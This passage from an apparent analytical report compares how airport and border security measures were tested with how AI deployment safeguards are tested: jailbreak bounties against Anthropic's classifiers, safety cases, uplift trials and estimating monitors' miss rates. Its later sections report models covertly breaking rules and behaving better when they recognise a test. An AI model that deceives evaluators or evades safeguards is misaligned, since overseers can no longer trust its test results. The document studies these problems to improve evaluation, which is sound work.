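
In the July trial, one monitor also shut down without alerting the customs officer, a fault that detection rates from Nevada would not have revealed. Outside a controlled test, the officer would have let cargo into the country believing the monitor had scanned it. The office planned to add a warning light.

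### Cancelled after $230 million

DHS first gave up on using the new monitors for the initial inspection but kept developing them for the second. Defense Daily reported that this smaller plan would cost about $350 million over ten years, while using the monitors for the initial inspection would have cost about $1.5 billion. After more field tests, the head of the detection office told Congress in July 2011 that the office would not seek to certify the monitors or deploy them on a large scale. By then the programme had cost roughly $230 million over five years, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011).

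Dan Lungren, the congressman who chaired a later hearing, called the machines a "costly failure", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Officials turn to cheaper detectors to find a terrorist's nuclear materials*. DHS answered at the hearing that it had learned lessons and that its programme management had become much more rigorous. GAO had estimated that the full deployment plan would cost about $2 billion. The machines did fail, but the certification rule, which the behaviour detection programme lacked, kept most of that money from being spent before later tests revealed their weaknesses.

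GAO later recorded that the office also spent $2.6 million on improving the old monitors in the 2010 fiscal year and $1.8 million in 2012.

### Managed Inclusion and its untested whole

In November 2012 the TSA began letting some ordinary passengers use the PreCheck fast lanes, where people usually walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. The agency called this Managed Inclusion. It wanted to fill lanes that were often half empty and to meet its target of giving at least 25% of passengers faster screening by the end of 2013.

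GAO described the process in December 2014. A device, typically an iPad, randomly selected some passengers for the faster lane. These passengers were not on a watch list, but the TSA had not judged them to be low risk before they arrived. Behaviour detection officers watched them in the queue. The passengers also walked past a sniffer dog or, at airports without dogs, officers swabbed some passengers' hands for traces of explosives. After passengers went through the metal detector, officers randomly chose some for a further check.

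The TSA had tested these layers separately and concluded that each was effective. It also argued that passengers in Managed Inclusion were more likely than others to be checked for explosives. This argument has merit, because a dog may be better at finding a bomb than an officer who asks people to take off their shoes. But the TSA had no valid evidence that one of the layers, behaviour detection, worked. Airports also didn't always meet the agency's requirements for hand swabs in early 2014.

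Nobody had tested the process as a whole, although a TSA office had recommended this in January 2013. Officials said testing would begin in October 2014 and take 12 to 18 months, but they couldn't show the auditors a plan. DHS agreed to follow accepted evaluation methods and brought in government statisticians to help. In November 2015, GAO reported that the TSA had scheduled further tests of the dogs and the behaviour detection officers but still had no plan for testing the whole process. By then the TSA had suspended the version that combined behaviour detection with hand swabs and kept the version with dogs.

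### Why the layers can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an airport uses both a dog and a hand swab on every passenger, and each catches 80% of people carrying explosives when testers try it alone. It is tempting to multiply the two miss rates, 20% and 20%, and conclude that only 4% of attackers would get past both. The correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by the dog × share of those that the swab also misses

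The second number is 20% only if the swab works as well on people the dog missed as on everyone else. But the two methods depend on traces of explosive, so an attacker who wraps a bomb carefully and washes his hands may defeat both. The table shows three possibilities for 100 attackers.

| Situation | Missed by dog | Missed by swab | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two layers fail independently | 20 | 20 | 4 |
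| Half of the attackers wrap the bomb well, and each layer misses 40% of those and none of the rest | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| The same 20 attackers defeat both layers | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Testing each layer separately gives the same results in all three rows, so the airport can tell the rows apart only by sending the same tester, with the same item, through both layers.

Multiplying miss rates can also overstate how often combined layers fail. If one layer misses only plastic explosives and the other misses only metal guns, nothing gets past both. This is the strongest argument for layered security, but it applies only when the layers have different weaknesses, which an agency has to check.

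Staff behavior can also make one layer's performance depend on another. An officer may search less carefully because she assumes the dog has already cleared everyone in her lane. A test of her searches in a separate room would not reveal this.

The TSA had measured the performance of its body scanners in a laboratory without including the officers who work with them. A scanner marks a suspicious spot on an outline of a body, and an officer then has to find out what is there. If a scanner marks 90% of hidden weapons and officers find 70% of the weapons it marks, the checkpoint catches only 63%. After GAO criticised this omission in 2014, the TSA included officers in its tests of the next generation of scanners.

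### Which aviation measures had data?

In GAO's 2017 review of six TSA measures, the kind of data varied a lot, and much of it had little to do with the hit rate.

| Measure | What the TSA had for 2015 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger prescreening | Number of records checked and of high-risk passengers identified | No count of the matches it missed |
| Checkpoint screening | Covert tests, inserted X-ray images, annual skills tests | Unreliable local tests, and image scores missing from some airports |
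| Checked baggage | Covert tests, annual skills tests | Local tests possibly unreliable |
| Explosives-detection dogs | Annual certification and covert tests | Duplicate entries, errors and possibly missing results |
| Behaviour detection | None | No valid evidence for most of its signs |
| Air marshals | None | Only a measure of how many priority flights they covered |

The TSA reported that it had checked 100% of more than 816 million passenger records against its lists. This shows that the computer system was running, but a system that missed half of the people on the lists could also check 100% of records.

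Nearly 95% of TSA screeners passed every part of their annual skills test at the first attempt in 2015, yet the agency's covert tests in the same period revealed weaknesses in checkpoint and checked-baggage screening. Both results can be true because the skills tests measure whether screeners can do a pat-down or search a bag properly in front of an examiner, while the covert tests measure whether they find a hidden item on a normal day.

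The TSA had no data on deterrence, but officials mentioned a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. The article is better evidence of deterrence than a long period without hijackings, because it connects an attacker's choice with a particular measure, but it can't show how many attacks the measure prevented. Researchers at a DHS-funded centre suggested letting covert testers choose their own method of attack, to see which measures they avoid. GAO thought such exercises could help, and DHS agreed to look for ways to measure deterrence.

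The agency also had a computer model for comparing combinations of measures, and used it in 2015 when deciding to send 146 more body scanners to airports that had none. The model used test data where available, and expert judgement for measures that had none, such as behaviour detection. A model can be useful even if some of its inputs are guesses, but its output can't replace a test of the combination it recommends.

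### How good are the agencies' excuses?

The agencies had four main reasons for their weak or missing tests: urgency, secrecy, cost and the constant change in a layered system.

Urgency is a good reason to act before a trial when a threat is new and specific, such as the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. It was a weaker reason in the two cases above. Managed Inclusion was partly a way to meet a target for faster screening. The detection office wanted 225 new monitors in place by the end of 2008, but the old monitors were already working, and customs officials said these monitors didn't slow trade significantly. The office rejected better masking materials to meet a June 2007 deadline, and cancelled the programme four years later.

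The argument for secrecy is stronger. The exact level of shielding in the government's guidance is classified, and publishing it would help smugglers decide how much lead to use. But that doesn't justify withholding results from auditors with security clearance. GAO didn't receive the final report on the 2008 Nevada tests until early April 2009, after DHS had commented on a draft of the audit.

DHS was right that nobody could test every way of hiding nuclear material, and GAO accepted that the 2008 tests were credible for the scenarios they covered. Still, the testers could have added a few loads that were both masked and shielded, even if that meant fewer runs with simpler loads.

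TSA officials said it was hard to evaluate a layered system that keeps changing in response to new threats. This is true, and the results of a three-year trial may describe a checkpoint setup that is no longer in use, which is a reason to run shorter and more frequent tests. The official who made this argument to GAO, a former TSA chief of staff, also said that comparing costs and effectiveness across the whole system would be helpful.

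### What auditors can judge from records

Auditors can learn a lot about a test without running one themselves. They can compare the plan with what the testers did, check whether a contractor had access to the test materials, look for duplicate entries in a database, and ask whether the comparator was treated fairly. These checks were enough to show that the 2007 Nevada results were unreliable.

The auditors' findings of bias did not show how good the radiation monitors were, because a biased test can give a flattering result for a good machine as well as a bad one. The auditors had no way to subtract the bias. The 2008 tests later showed that the monitors' advantage in detecting certain materials largely disappeared with slightly more shielding. Similarly, GAO found that nobody had tested the whole Managed Inclusion process, but the process might still have been safer than ordinary screening,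 as the TSA believed.

Simulations based on real records fall between an audit and a new trial. The detection office had about 7,000 usable recordings of ordinary cargo passing through the monitors at a seaport, and recordings of the radiation from nuclear materials. A computer can combine the two to estimate whether a monitor would have detected uranium in each container. This is like inserting pictures of guns into X-ray images of real luggage, and it allows thousands of tests without taking any uranium to a port.

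GAO wanted DHS to complete these simulations before deciding on certification. DHS agreed they were useful but said its experts did not consider them necessary. GAO had the better case, because the field trials were months behind schedule, which left time for the simulations. But simulations can't replace tests with real equipment and staff. Replaying old recordings on a computer would not have revealed that a monitor could stop working without alerting anyone.

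## How are the safeguards on deployed AI systems tested now?

A developer can test an AI safeguard by sending it thousands of saved attack prompts and counting how many it blocks, much as the detection office could test radiation monitors on stored recordings. Developers also pay people to attack their systems, and they run filters on ordinary traffic to see how many requests the filters refuse. These tests can uncover serious weaknesses, but few have a control group, and the company that built the safeguard often runs the test and scores the answers.

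### The main safeguards

A deployment safeguard is a measure that limits misuse of an AI system once people are using it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, list the safeguards they expect leading AI companies to use. The last column gives one way to test each.

| Safeguard | What it does | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Send the same attacks to the model with and without this training |
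| Input and output classifiers | Filter requests and answers with separate models | Stored attacks, paid attackers and a sample of ordinary traffic |
| Identity checks | Make it hard to open a new account after a ban | Ask a red team to open accounts |
| Account bans and reports to the police | Remove people who keep making suspicious requests | Measure how much time bans cost a red team |
| Bounties | Pay people who report a way past the safeguards | Check whether they bring in attacks the developer had missed |
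| Patching | Retrains the filters on newly found attacks | Repeat the attack, and variants of it, after the repair |

The published evidence seems much better for classifiers than for other safeguards. Identity checks are especially hard to test, because a real attacker might buy a stolen identity and a company can't ask its red team to do that. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking experts to estimate how much such illegal methods would help an attacker.

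### The UK institute's five principles

The UK government has a body that tests AI models, which changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out altogether and those that keep the others working over time.
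3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, and have third parties collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since people will find new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

This is sensible advice, and the first step resembles pre-specification. But the institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks, and a test can't show whether that requirement is met unless it includes a number. DHS had at least told the makers of its radiation monitors to cut referrals by 80%. A developer could also follow all five steps without using a control group.

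The AI Security Institute's later paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, raises the question of what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk, and cites the work of Clymer and colleagues as one possible answer.

### Turning red-team hours into risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer who has to show that the expected harm from one kind of misuse stays below a threshold. They assume the attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

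Experts begin by writing a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many each person has got answered after each hour of work. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their totals. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. Adding the two times together ignores the possibility that someone who is good at evading one safeguard may be good at evading the other, which is also the weakness of multiplying the miss rates of a dog and a hand swab.

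The developer then estimates uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI than without it:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

uplift = expected harm with the guarded AI − expected harm without AI

The average covers everyone who might try, from people who give up after a month to people who persist for a year. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If evading them takes six weeks, someone who has worked for three months is only as far along as someone who has spent half that time with an unguarded AI. In this invented example, ten people try each year:

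| Time they will spend | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 5% | 20% | 18% |

The expected number of successes per year is 0.08 without AI, 0.41 with the unguarded AI and 0.24 with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift by about half, from 0.33 to 0.16. Most of the remaining uplift (0.13) comes from the one patient attacker, for whom six weeks makes little difference.

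Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and say that some are false, although they think each can be made conservative, meaning wrong in the safe direction:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
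- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded AI.
- They need a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

The independence assumption fails as soon as somebody posts a working attack online, so the researchers also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who reacted within one month would have acted in time. But that delay depends on the example's parameters, and the researchers leave open how to handle threats that need only a few answers or a few days.

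They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is still useful because outsiders can dispute a stated guess about how long attackers will persist, whereas they can do little with a bare assurance that thousands of hours of red-teaming were enough.

### A bounty without a control group

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed tests of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, using artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons.

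Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and the researchers estimated that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine reports answered more than six.

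This result is less impressive because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that refused everything would have had a perfect record. The bounty also had no control group attacking a model without the classifiers for the same prizes, so the result can't show how much protection the classifiers added.

A bounty can show that a safeguard is breakable and put a rough upper limit on how easily it breaks. By the rule of three, no success in 4,720 hours is compatible with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours, assuming each hour of attack is equally likely to succeed. No success among 183 people is compatible with as many as about 1.6% of such people being able to find one, which would be a lot of people if the system had millions of users.

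The outcome measure also had problems. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the automatic grading, so some answers that counted as harmful were probably not very useful. Half the detail was enough for a payment, so participants had no reason to continue after reaching it.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it, and the researchers didn't count it against the classifiers. This is reasonable for measuring how well the classifiers recognise harmful text, but less reasonable for testing whether the safeguard works, since an attacker gets the answer whichever part failed. The radiation monitor that shut down without alerting anyone was a similar case.

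The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against one with refusal training, and 0.5% once the input and output classifiers were added. However, the participants had written these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing the meaning of the question. Attackers facing only refusal training would have written different prompts, and more than 14% might have worked.

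### From 86% to 4.4%

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and tested it on 5,681 automatically generated attacks that used techniques missing from the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers.

This test has a proper comparator because both systems faced the same attacks, and the difference between them is far too large to be chance. But all the attacks concerned the same ten questions, which makes the effective sample smaller. If the intra-cluster correlation within a question were 0.05, the 5,681 attacks would provide only as much information as about 190 independent ones. Questions certainly differed in difficulty in the earlier bounty, where more than 30 reports answered the easiest and only four answered the hardest.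 A human attacker would also adapt to a refusal, which stored attacks can't do.

The classifiers added few wrongful refusals. In 5,000 conversations from ordinary users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic pointed out that the increase was not statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance, because a filter placed on top of a model will almost certainly add some refusals. The size of the increase is more useful to know, and if all 19 were due to the classifiers, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues reported a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

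For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break the safeguards on a model. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

The attackers' task was easier in the demo than it would be in real life, because they got feedback from a grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. The demo still showed that one person with one good method could get past a system that blocked more than 95% of stored attacks.

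Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours on the prototype and one in 3,700 hours on the demo system, but this difference doesn't show that the prototype was stronger. If both systems were equally strong and testers found one universal jailbreak in the combined 8,420 hours, it would be in the demo 44% of the time. The two contests also had different questions, participants and prizes.

### The 2026 successor

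Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by putting the old design and three new ones through similar bounties. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
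|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The old system's measured vulnerability rate was nearly four times the final system's, but if the two were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The three new designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, though nobody planned the comparison in advance. By the formula for two proportions, reliably detecting a halving of the old rate would take about 2.5 million queries against each system,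 and more if queries from the same person are alike.

Nobody randomly assigned attackers to systems. The classifiers guarded three different Claude models across the rounds, and the researchers also changed the questions and the prizes. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. They may be right, but different prizes could easily attract different people.

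No participant found a universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty for the two-stage version had also produced none that answered every question in similar detail to an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the study's best evidence that a clean record in a bounty proves little about how well a system resists determined attackers.

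To measure refusals, the researchers had the final system score a month of real requests from December 2025 without blocking any. It would have refused 0.05% of them. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct if the baseline is the 0.38% figure from 2025. The drop is about a third if the baseline is the 0.073% that the old design refused in the 2026 comparison.

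If one request in a million were dangerous and the classifiers caught every one, a refusal rate of 0.05% would still mean about 500 harmless requests refused for each dangerous one. That many errors may be tolerable when the only result is a refusal, but it would be far too many for reporting people to the police, so Clymer and colleagues sensibly have a human review such cases.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

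A filter can prevent harm only if the AI behind it would otherwise help people do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI gives such help. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

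The trial followed much of the advice in earlier sections. The researchers registered it in advance and named a primary outcome, completion of the three core tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before staff assessed them. Participants unavoidably knew which group they were in.

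Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis, fitting a statistical model to the results of all five tasks.

| Measure | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks completed (primary outcome) | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, estimated by the later model | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
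| A "typical" task, estimated by the later model | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical task of the same general kind, not a corrected version of the main result, and its interval still includes the possibility of no effect. All three rows are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate and with AI lowering it somewhat.

The main reason is that only nine people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the low success rate they observed, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilots might have revealed how hard the tasks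 were.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. The count of 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

The trial tested access to AI, not a safeguard. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, and no group used a filtered version. A perfect filter would in effect have left the AI group with only the internet, like the internet group, so the difference between the groups estimates the most that a filter could have prevented on these tasks. It doesn't measure how much of that a real filter would prevent. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the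 worst case.

### When a model recognises the test

Researchers can keep an airport officer from knowing which passengers are actors, but keeping an AI model from detecting that a request is a test is harder. A model that detects a test may refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, or less often because its answer would have no real consequences.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 80% of tests. The developer will measure a refusal rate of about 97%. Real attackers, whose requests don't look like tests, will succeed 10% of the time instead of the expected 3%.

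Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports tests, run with OpenAI, of whether models secretly break rules and whether special training reduces this. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2.3% before the training to 4.5% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. In a separate experimental training run with no safety training, it rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

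The special training also cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But Apollo Research found that o3 behaved better when it reasoned about being tested, so part of this improvement may have occurred because the model thought it was being tested. These tests measured a model's own conduct, and the size of the effect could be quite different when a user asks for help with a weapon.

Counting explicit remarks probably understates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six openly available models it covers distinguish internally between tests and real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index used for polygraphs, where 0.5 is chance.

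Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, using questions chosen to bring out each model's best performance. This doesn't show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Some of the apparent skill may also come from irrelevant clues, such as which model wrote a real-use transcript. That explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and the researchers adjusted for it.

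Measuring how easily models recognise tests is a useful check on blinding, like asking searchers to guess which group a passenger came from. A developer can then replace the tests that models recognise most easily. Running a filter on real traffic avoids the problem of recognisable tests, but it mainly measures false alarms, since real attacks are rare and nobody has labelled them.

A separate classifier, too, may detect artificial attacks by their style instead of their content, just as X-ray screeners may notice the editing in an inserted picture of a gun.

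This also weakens the assumption in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. They assumed this partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Recognising a test is only one of the skills a model needs to do that, but the later figures make this reason less reassuring than it was in 2025.

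### Who runs the tests and who sees the data

Outsiders carried out the attacks in Anthropic's bounties, but the company chose the questions, set the prizes, graded the answers with AI models and wrote the reports. All the researchers behind the 2026 system work at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues published the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers normally judge only the paper, not the logs behind it. The inventors of the airport interview CCE had similar control over their own trial.

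The company deserves credit for publishing results that weaken its case, such as the 44% refusal rate and the universal jailbreak in the public demo. But the 2026 study gives precise counts for the bounties and only one sentence about the experts who broke the two-stage version. That sentence leaves out how many experts tried, how long they took and how many questions their attacks answered.

Government institutes provide some outside testing. The UK institute has tested the safeguards on models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before and after release. Anthropic thanks the institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the 2026 system, but the main text doesn't give their results separately. The UK institute is also not fully independent, since it consulted developers on its principles and some of its staff helped write the example safety case.

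The biology trial was more independent of the companies whose models it tested, but not fully independent. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and blind scoring made it hard for anyone to influence the main result.

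GAO had much better access when it examined the behaviour detection study, because it could rerun the contractor's analysis on the contractor's records. An auditor with similar access to a classifier test could regrade a sample of answers, check how many of the refused requests were harmless, and find out what the outside experts had tried. The auditor could withhold any details that would help attackers.

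Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that third-party assessments should also cover training runs. In the experimental run with OpenAI, for example, researchers found the rise from 2.0% to 20.6% by comparing an early version of the model with a late one. An auditor who received only the finished model could not have seen that rise.

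## What would a controlled trial of an AI safeguard look like?

A company that monitors its AI system for misuse knows how many accounts it has flagged, but not how many violators it has missed. Bounties and stored attacks don't measure that either. The first design below estimates the number missed, and the second tests how much a safeguarded AI still helps people with a task it should refuse. The figures in both designs are invented.

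### Estimating how many violators a monitor misses

Suppose that people use 1,000,000 accounts in a given month, and the company's monitoring system flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers apply one checklist to all 2,000 flagged accounts and to a random 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged ones. They find 500 violators among the flagged accounts and 5 in the unflagged sample. The hit rate follows in four steps:

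1. Violators make up 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%, of the unflagged sample.
2. The same share of all 998,000 unflagged accounts is about 499 missed violators.
3. With the 500 that the monitor flagged, there are about 999 violators in total.
4. The hit rate is 500 / 999, or 50%.

A flagged account is about 250 times as likely as a randomly chosen one to belong to a violator (25% versus 0.1%), but the monitor misses half of the violators.

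The figure of 499 depends on only five accounts. With five finds, the 95% interval for the average number of finds in such a sample runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the monitor could have missed anywhere from 162 to 1,164 violators. That puts the hit rate between 30% (500 of 1,664) and 76% (500 of 662). Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) compares several ways to calculate such intervals for document searches. The method Webber recommends gives a slightly narrower range here, about 31% to 72%.

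If reviewers keep finding violators at the same rate, a larger sample has this effect:

| Unflagged accounts reviewed | Violators found | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 30% to 76% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 39% to 62% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 43% to 57% |

Whether a larger sample is worth the extra work depends on the hit rate the company needs. The smallest sample is enough to show that the monitor falls short of 80%, but only the largest can show whether it reaches 60%. At five minutes per account, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to get through the largest sample.

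A sample that is too small can make the monitor look perfect. With 1,000 unflagged accounts, the reviewers would have a 61% chance of finding no violators, in which case the estimated hit rate would be 100%. Webber warned that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. Reporting the confidence interval removes most of this advantage, since by the rule of three the true hit rate could still be as low as 14%.

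Reviewers can also save work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this on 1.7 million online comments. They took the comments that a simple keyword filter had let through, used a second classifier to group them by how toxic they seemed, and sampled within each group. The best version needed up to half as many labels as a simple random sample. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still make the final judgements. The saving might be smaller for account monitoring because violators are rarer. Of the comments that passed the filter, 4.1% were toxic, about 80 times the share of violators among the unflagged accounts here.

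The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. The keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments, so Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and the hit rate instead. Some platforms already have much of the data they would need. Facebook, for example, has people label samples of content and publishes estimates of what share of the content users see breaks its rules.

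### Reviewers who don't know which accounts were flagged

Before the review, a computer should shuffle all 12,000 accounts and hide the flag, the monitor's score and any warnings the company sent. Otherwise the reviewers could repeat the mistake of the SPOT officers, who knew which passengers had been flagged as suspicious. Suppose the monitor's true hit rate is 50%. If reviewers recognise 90% of violators among flagged accounts but only 60% among unflagged ones, the estimated hit rate rises to 60%. An equal recognition rate in both groups, such as 80%, would leave the estimate at 50%.

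Wrongly labeling innocent accounts as violators distorts the estimated hit rate more, because nearly all unflagged accounts are innocent. If reviewers mislabel one innocent account in 1,000, they will report about 15 violators in the unflagged sample instead of 5, and the estimated hit rate will fall to 25%. A second reviewer should therefore check every account the first calls a violator, again without knowing whether the monitor flagged it.

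Even perfect blinding doesn't help reviewers recognise someone who spreads a dangerous project over ten accounts and asks one harmless-looking question from each. The hit rate covers only violators whom reviewers can identify with the checklist. To test for better-hidden misuse, the company could have a red team open accounts, then separately report how many of them the monitor flags.

### Three groups and a harmless task

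The second design measures what people achieve. Volunteers with little training attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. A computer randomly assigns them to three groups, or arms: internet only, internet plus an AI without the safeguard, or internet plus the same AI with it. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory had only the first two arms.

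A filter against biological weapons would normally ignore a harmless task, so the developer has to make a version that treats the task as forbidden. Anthropic, for example, could add the task to a copy of the written list used to train its classifiers, then train a test version from that copy. The trial would measure how well this kind of filter works, though the filter customers face might be better or worse.

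If 5% of the internet group and 15% of the group with the unguarded AI succeed, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 137 people per group. Finding that difference would show that the unguarded AI raises the success rate, but not that the safeguard prevents the increase.

The most important comparison is between the safeguarded AI and the internet alone, because to justify releasing the AI, the developer has to show that the safeguarded version adds little to what people can already do. Comparing the two AI groups would measure the safeguard's effect, but even an effective safeguard could leave too much risk. If 5% of people succeeded with the internet alone and the safeguard cut the AI success rate from 15% to 10%, people would still be twice as likely to succeed with the safeguarded AI as with the internet alone.

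It isn't enough to find no significant difference between those two groups. With 137 people in each, a trial would find none about 65% of the time even if the safeguard left the success rate at 10%. The developer needs a non-inferiority test, with a margin of, for example, 5 percentage points. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, this takes about 298 people per arm. Here are four possible results, assuming that 15 of the 298 people in the internet group succeed:

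| Successes with the safeguarded AI | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 298 | 0 | −3.5 to +3.5 | Pass |
| 18 of 298 | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.7 | Pass |
| 24 of 298 | +3.0 | −0.9 to +7.0 | Fail, though the difference is not significant |
| 45 of 298 | +10.1 | +5.3 to +14.8 | Fail |

The unguarded arm can be smaller, at about 115 people, because the effect to be detected is larger. This makes the total about 710. But the trial succeeds only if both comparisons come out as expected, and with 80% power for each, at least one could fail by chance up to 40% of the time. Raising the power of each to 90% takes about 950 people in total.

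Few trials of this kind have been that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A margin of 5 points is also wide when only 5% succeed without AI, since it allows the success rate to almost double. A margin of 2 points would require about 1,860 people per arm.

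Anthropic ran a three-arm trial with 30 experts in 2024, according to a survey of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The trial used two versions of Claude 3, one with harmlessness training and one trained only to be helpful, and found no significant uplift. If the arms were equal, each had ten people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

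### Keeping the three groups apart

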